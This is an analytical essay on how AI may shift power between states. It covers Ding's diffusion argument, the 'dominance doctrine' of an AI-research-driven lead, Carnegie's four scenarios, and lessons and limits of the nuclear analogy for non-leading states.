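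Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a general-purpose technology, one that most industries can use, matters less than spreading it through the economy. Spreading it takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineers across American industry. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. But American companies put computers to wider use, and American universities trained more people to program them.

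If AI follows this pattern, non-leading states have time. American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920, some forty years after the first power stations opened. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar argument about Britain and Canada. It argues that for most uses, from manufacturing to shipping, a model near the front of the field is good enough if organisations integrate it well into their work. It makes an exception for some military systems, where being milliseconds faster than an enemy may matter. The Tony Blair Institute also expects countries to get most of AI's value from deploying and adapting models rather than training them.

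Ding's cases differ from the position of most states today in two ways. He compares great powers, which provides little evidence about small economies. The adopters in his cases also had secure access to the technology, since no foreign government could switch off a machine tool that an American factory had bought. A hospital that relies on a model hosted in another country can lose access to it at any time.

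General-purpose technologies have also strengthened some states at the expense of others. OpenAI argues that broad advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons. Its examples are the telegraph, the marine chronometer (which let ships work out their longitude), and the steamships and quinine that helped European armies enter new territory. Countries that had been safe from European navies no longer were, so a slow adopter could lose much more than economic growth.

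The main reply to Ding is that AI could move too fast for adoption to catch up. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts.
2. The state with the best AI then improves it fastest, and its lead grows.
3. That state uses the lead to develop weapons and defences that others cannot match.
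4. It disables its rivals' forces or AI programmes, or forces them to give up by threatening to do so.

The formula for the lag shows why a few months could matter. Suppose automation cut the doubling time from four months to one. The gap to a rival that stayed four months behind would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. If the doubling time kept shrinking, the gap would keep growing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes this when it predicts that the leader's advantage can only increase once AI has automated most AI research.

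Each step has its critics. Rendall and colleagues report the objection that new ideas still have to go through procurement, production and training, all of which take time. Some writers fear that advanced AI could locate missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, which would cancel other states' nuclear deterrents. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erode any lead, as they did in the 1940s.

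The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical test of the dominance doctrine, and it weighs against the doctrine. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and still did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the doctrine depends most on AI being able to design better AI, and this case does not test that step because a small stock of bombs could not be used to design better bombs.

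Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) takes a position between Ding and the dominance doctrine. It calls a lead at the frontier "essential but insufficient", because breakthroughs made with commercial models will spread quickly, including to America's rivals. Washington would have a short time to turn each breakthrough into a lasting advantage. This describes the American problem, but allies face the same one with less warning, since they usually learn of a new capability later.

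The disagreement depends on whether AI's main value is economic or military, a distinction AI Frontiers draws. A leader can keep a weapon to itself, but to gain economically it must spread AI through its own economy and preferably its allies', which is hard to do under strict secrecy. In 2026 Fable 5 had both kinds of value, since companies used it for ordinary work and the US government restricted it over its hacking abilities. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, expects the military side to grow. He thinks trade ties give enough protection while AI remains mostly civilian, but that states will need stronger leverage if their security comes to depend on models close to the frontier.

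### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment reduce these uncertainties to two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium" over cheap or open models. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, because the gains come from enormous compute and developers have learned to block distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and its models pull further ahead of China's. Security agencies then push to limit who can use the best models. Some allied government agencies might get access, but the public would not. Carnegie's advice to seek leverage at supply-chain chokepoints matters most in this world.

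The names of the other three scenarios suggest which of the remaining combinations each one covers. Carnegie does not match its scenarios to the nuclear and space races, so the historical columns below are an inference.

| Scenario | Speed and premium | Lessons that hold best | Lessons that hold least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | Belgium's uranium: bargain early, because the buyer will look for other sources | Britain's 1952 bomb: a late, weaker version is enough |
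| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Polaris: access depends on standing with the leader. Ariane: a joint programme has time to succeed | India's PARAM computer: ordinary parts soon catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast, small | India's several nuclear suppliers: spread purchases and keep a substitute ready | Ariane: a project can take six years and still find a market |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | South Korea's reactors: import first, learn, then export | The McMahon Act: losing access does years of harm |

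The nuclear race was most like Tiered Access. The leaders kept a large advantage, the technology changed slowly enough for others to plan around it, and access depended on political relations. A state that expects AI to follow this pattern has good reason to study Nassau and the 123 agreements. In Adopt for Advantage, AI would resemble the technologies that Ding studies, and a foreign supplier's refusal would matter less because other suppliers could replace it.

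By this classification, mid-2026 looked different depending on the use. Progress was fast, and for office work the premium was small, as in Transform or Die. For finding software flaws, Mythos 5 had no clear equal, which is closer to Chokepoint World. A government may therefore need both an open model for its ministries and a negotiated right of access for its power companies.

Carnegie warns that the two variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute may both speed up progress and increase the leader's advantage. Under the lag formula, the gap also widens if *L* stays constant while *d* falls, so faster progress alone can push a country from one scenario into another. Carnegie therefore favours measures that help in several scenarios, but does not advise waiting for certainty. It cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the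 2010s as bets that a more cautious government would have missed, though we know about both because they succeeded.

### What a review of the nuclear analogy found

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history on the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The similarities cited most often are that both technologies have civilian and military uses, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and could do harm on a global scale. The differences include AI's basis in software, its speed, the leading role of private companies and the lack of a shared view of its dangers like the one that formed after Hiroshima.

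Hatz concludes that the analogy can be useful in three ways despite these differences. First, it provides concepts, such as the deterrence theory that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it, and some researchers infer that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's advantage. Third, the analogy makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of their most powerful technology.

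The studies Hatz reviews are sceptical of the most popular idea borrowed from nuclear policy, an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, because software spreads and changes faster than nuclear material and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some propose hybrids instead, such as an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI while sharing its benefits. Hatz notes, however, that clubs of advanced states risk deepening the divide between rich and poor countries, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

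The review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of whether it is sound. Hatz searched only for English-language work and excluded articles that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so writers who think the comparison is a mistake were less likely to be included. None of her four subject areas is the position of non-leading states, the topic that matters most for applying the cases of Britain, India or South Korea to AI.

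### Few cases, famous successes and Cold War conditions

Ord points out that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and other researchers in the review add that there was only one nuclear transition. The record for non-leading states is slightly larger but still small. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and about a dozen have put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. Many of these cases also influenced each other, so they are not independent evidence. For example, India's 1974 test changed the treatment of South Korea, Taiwan and Japan.

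Successful programmes also leave more evidence. Ariane has a company, official histories and customers who remember it, while few people outside the field have heard of Europa. States that considered a programme and decided against it leave the least evidence, although their decision may have been the most common one. Surviving documents also often come from the stronger side, such as the State Department's minutes of the 1951 uranium talks.

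The most important difference may be the Cold War. The United States feared that its allies would fall to the Soviet Union or build their own bombs, which gave Adenauer, Macmillan and Park bargaining power. Today the United States and China compete for partners through Pax Silica and WAICO, but they also trade heavily with each other, and many states buy from both. The June 2026 directive made no exception for allies.

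Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue, in a study Hatz reports on, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI will follow until the leading powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is at most a start toward that shared idea.
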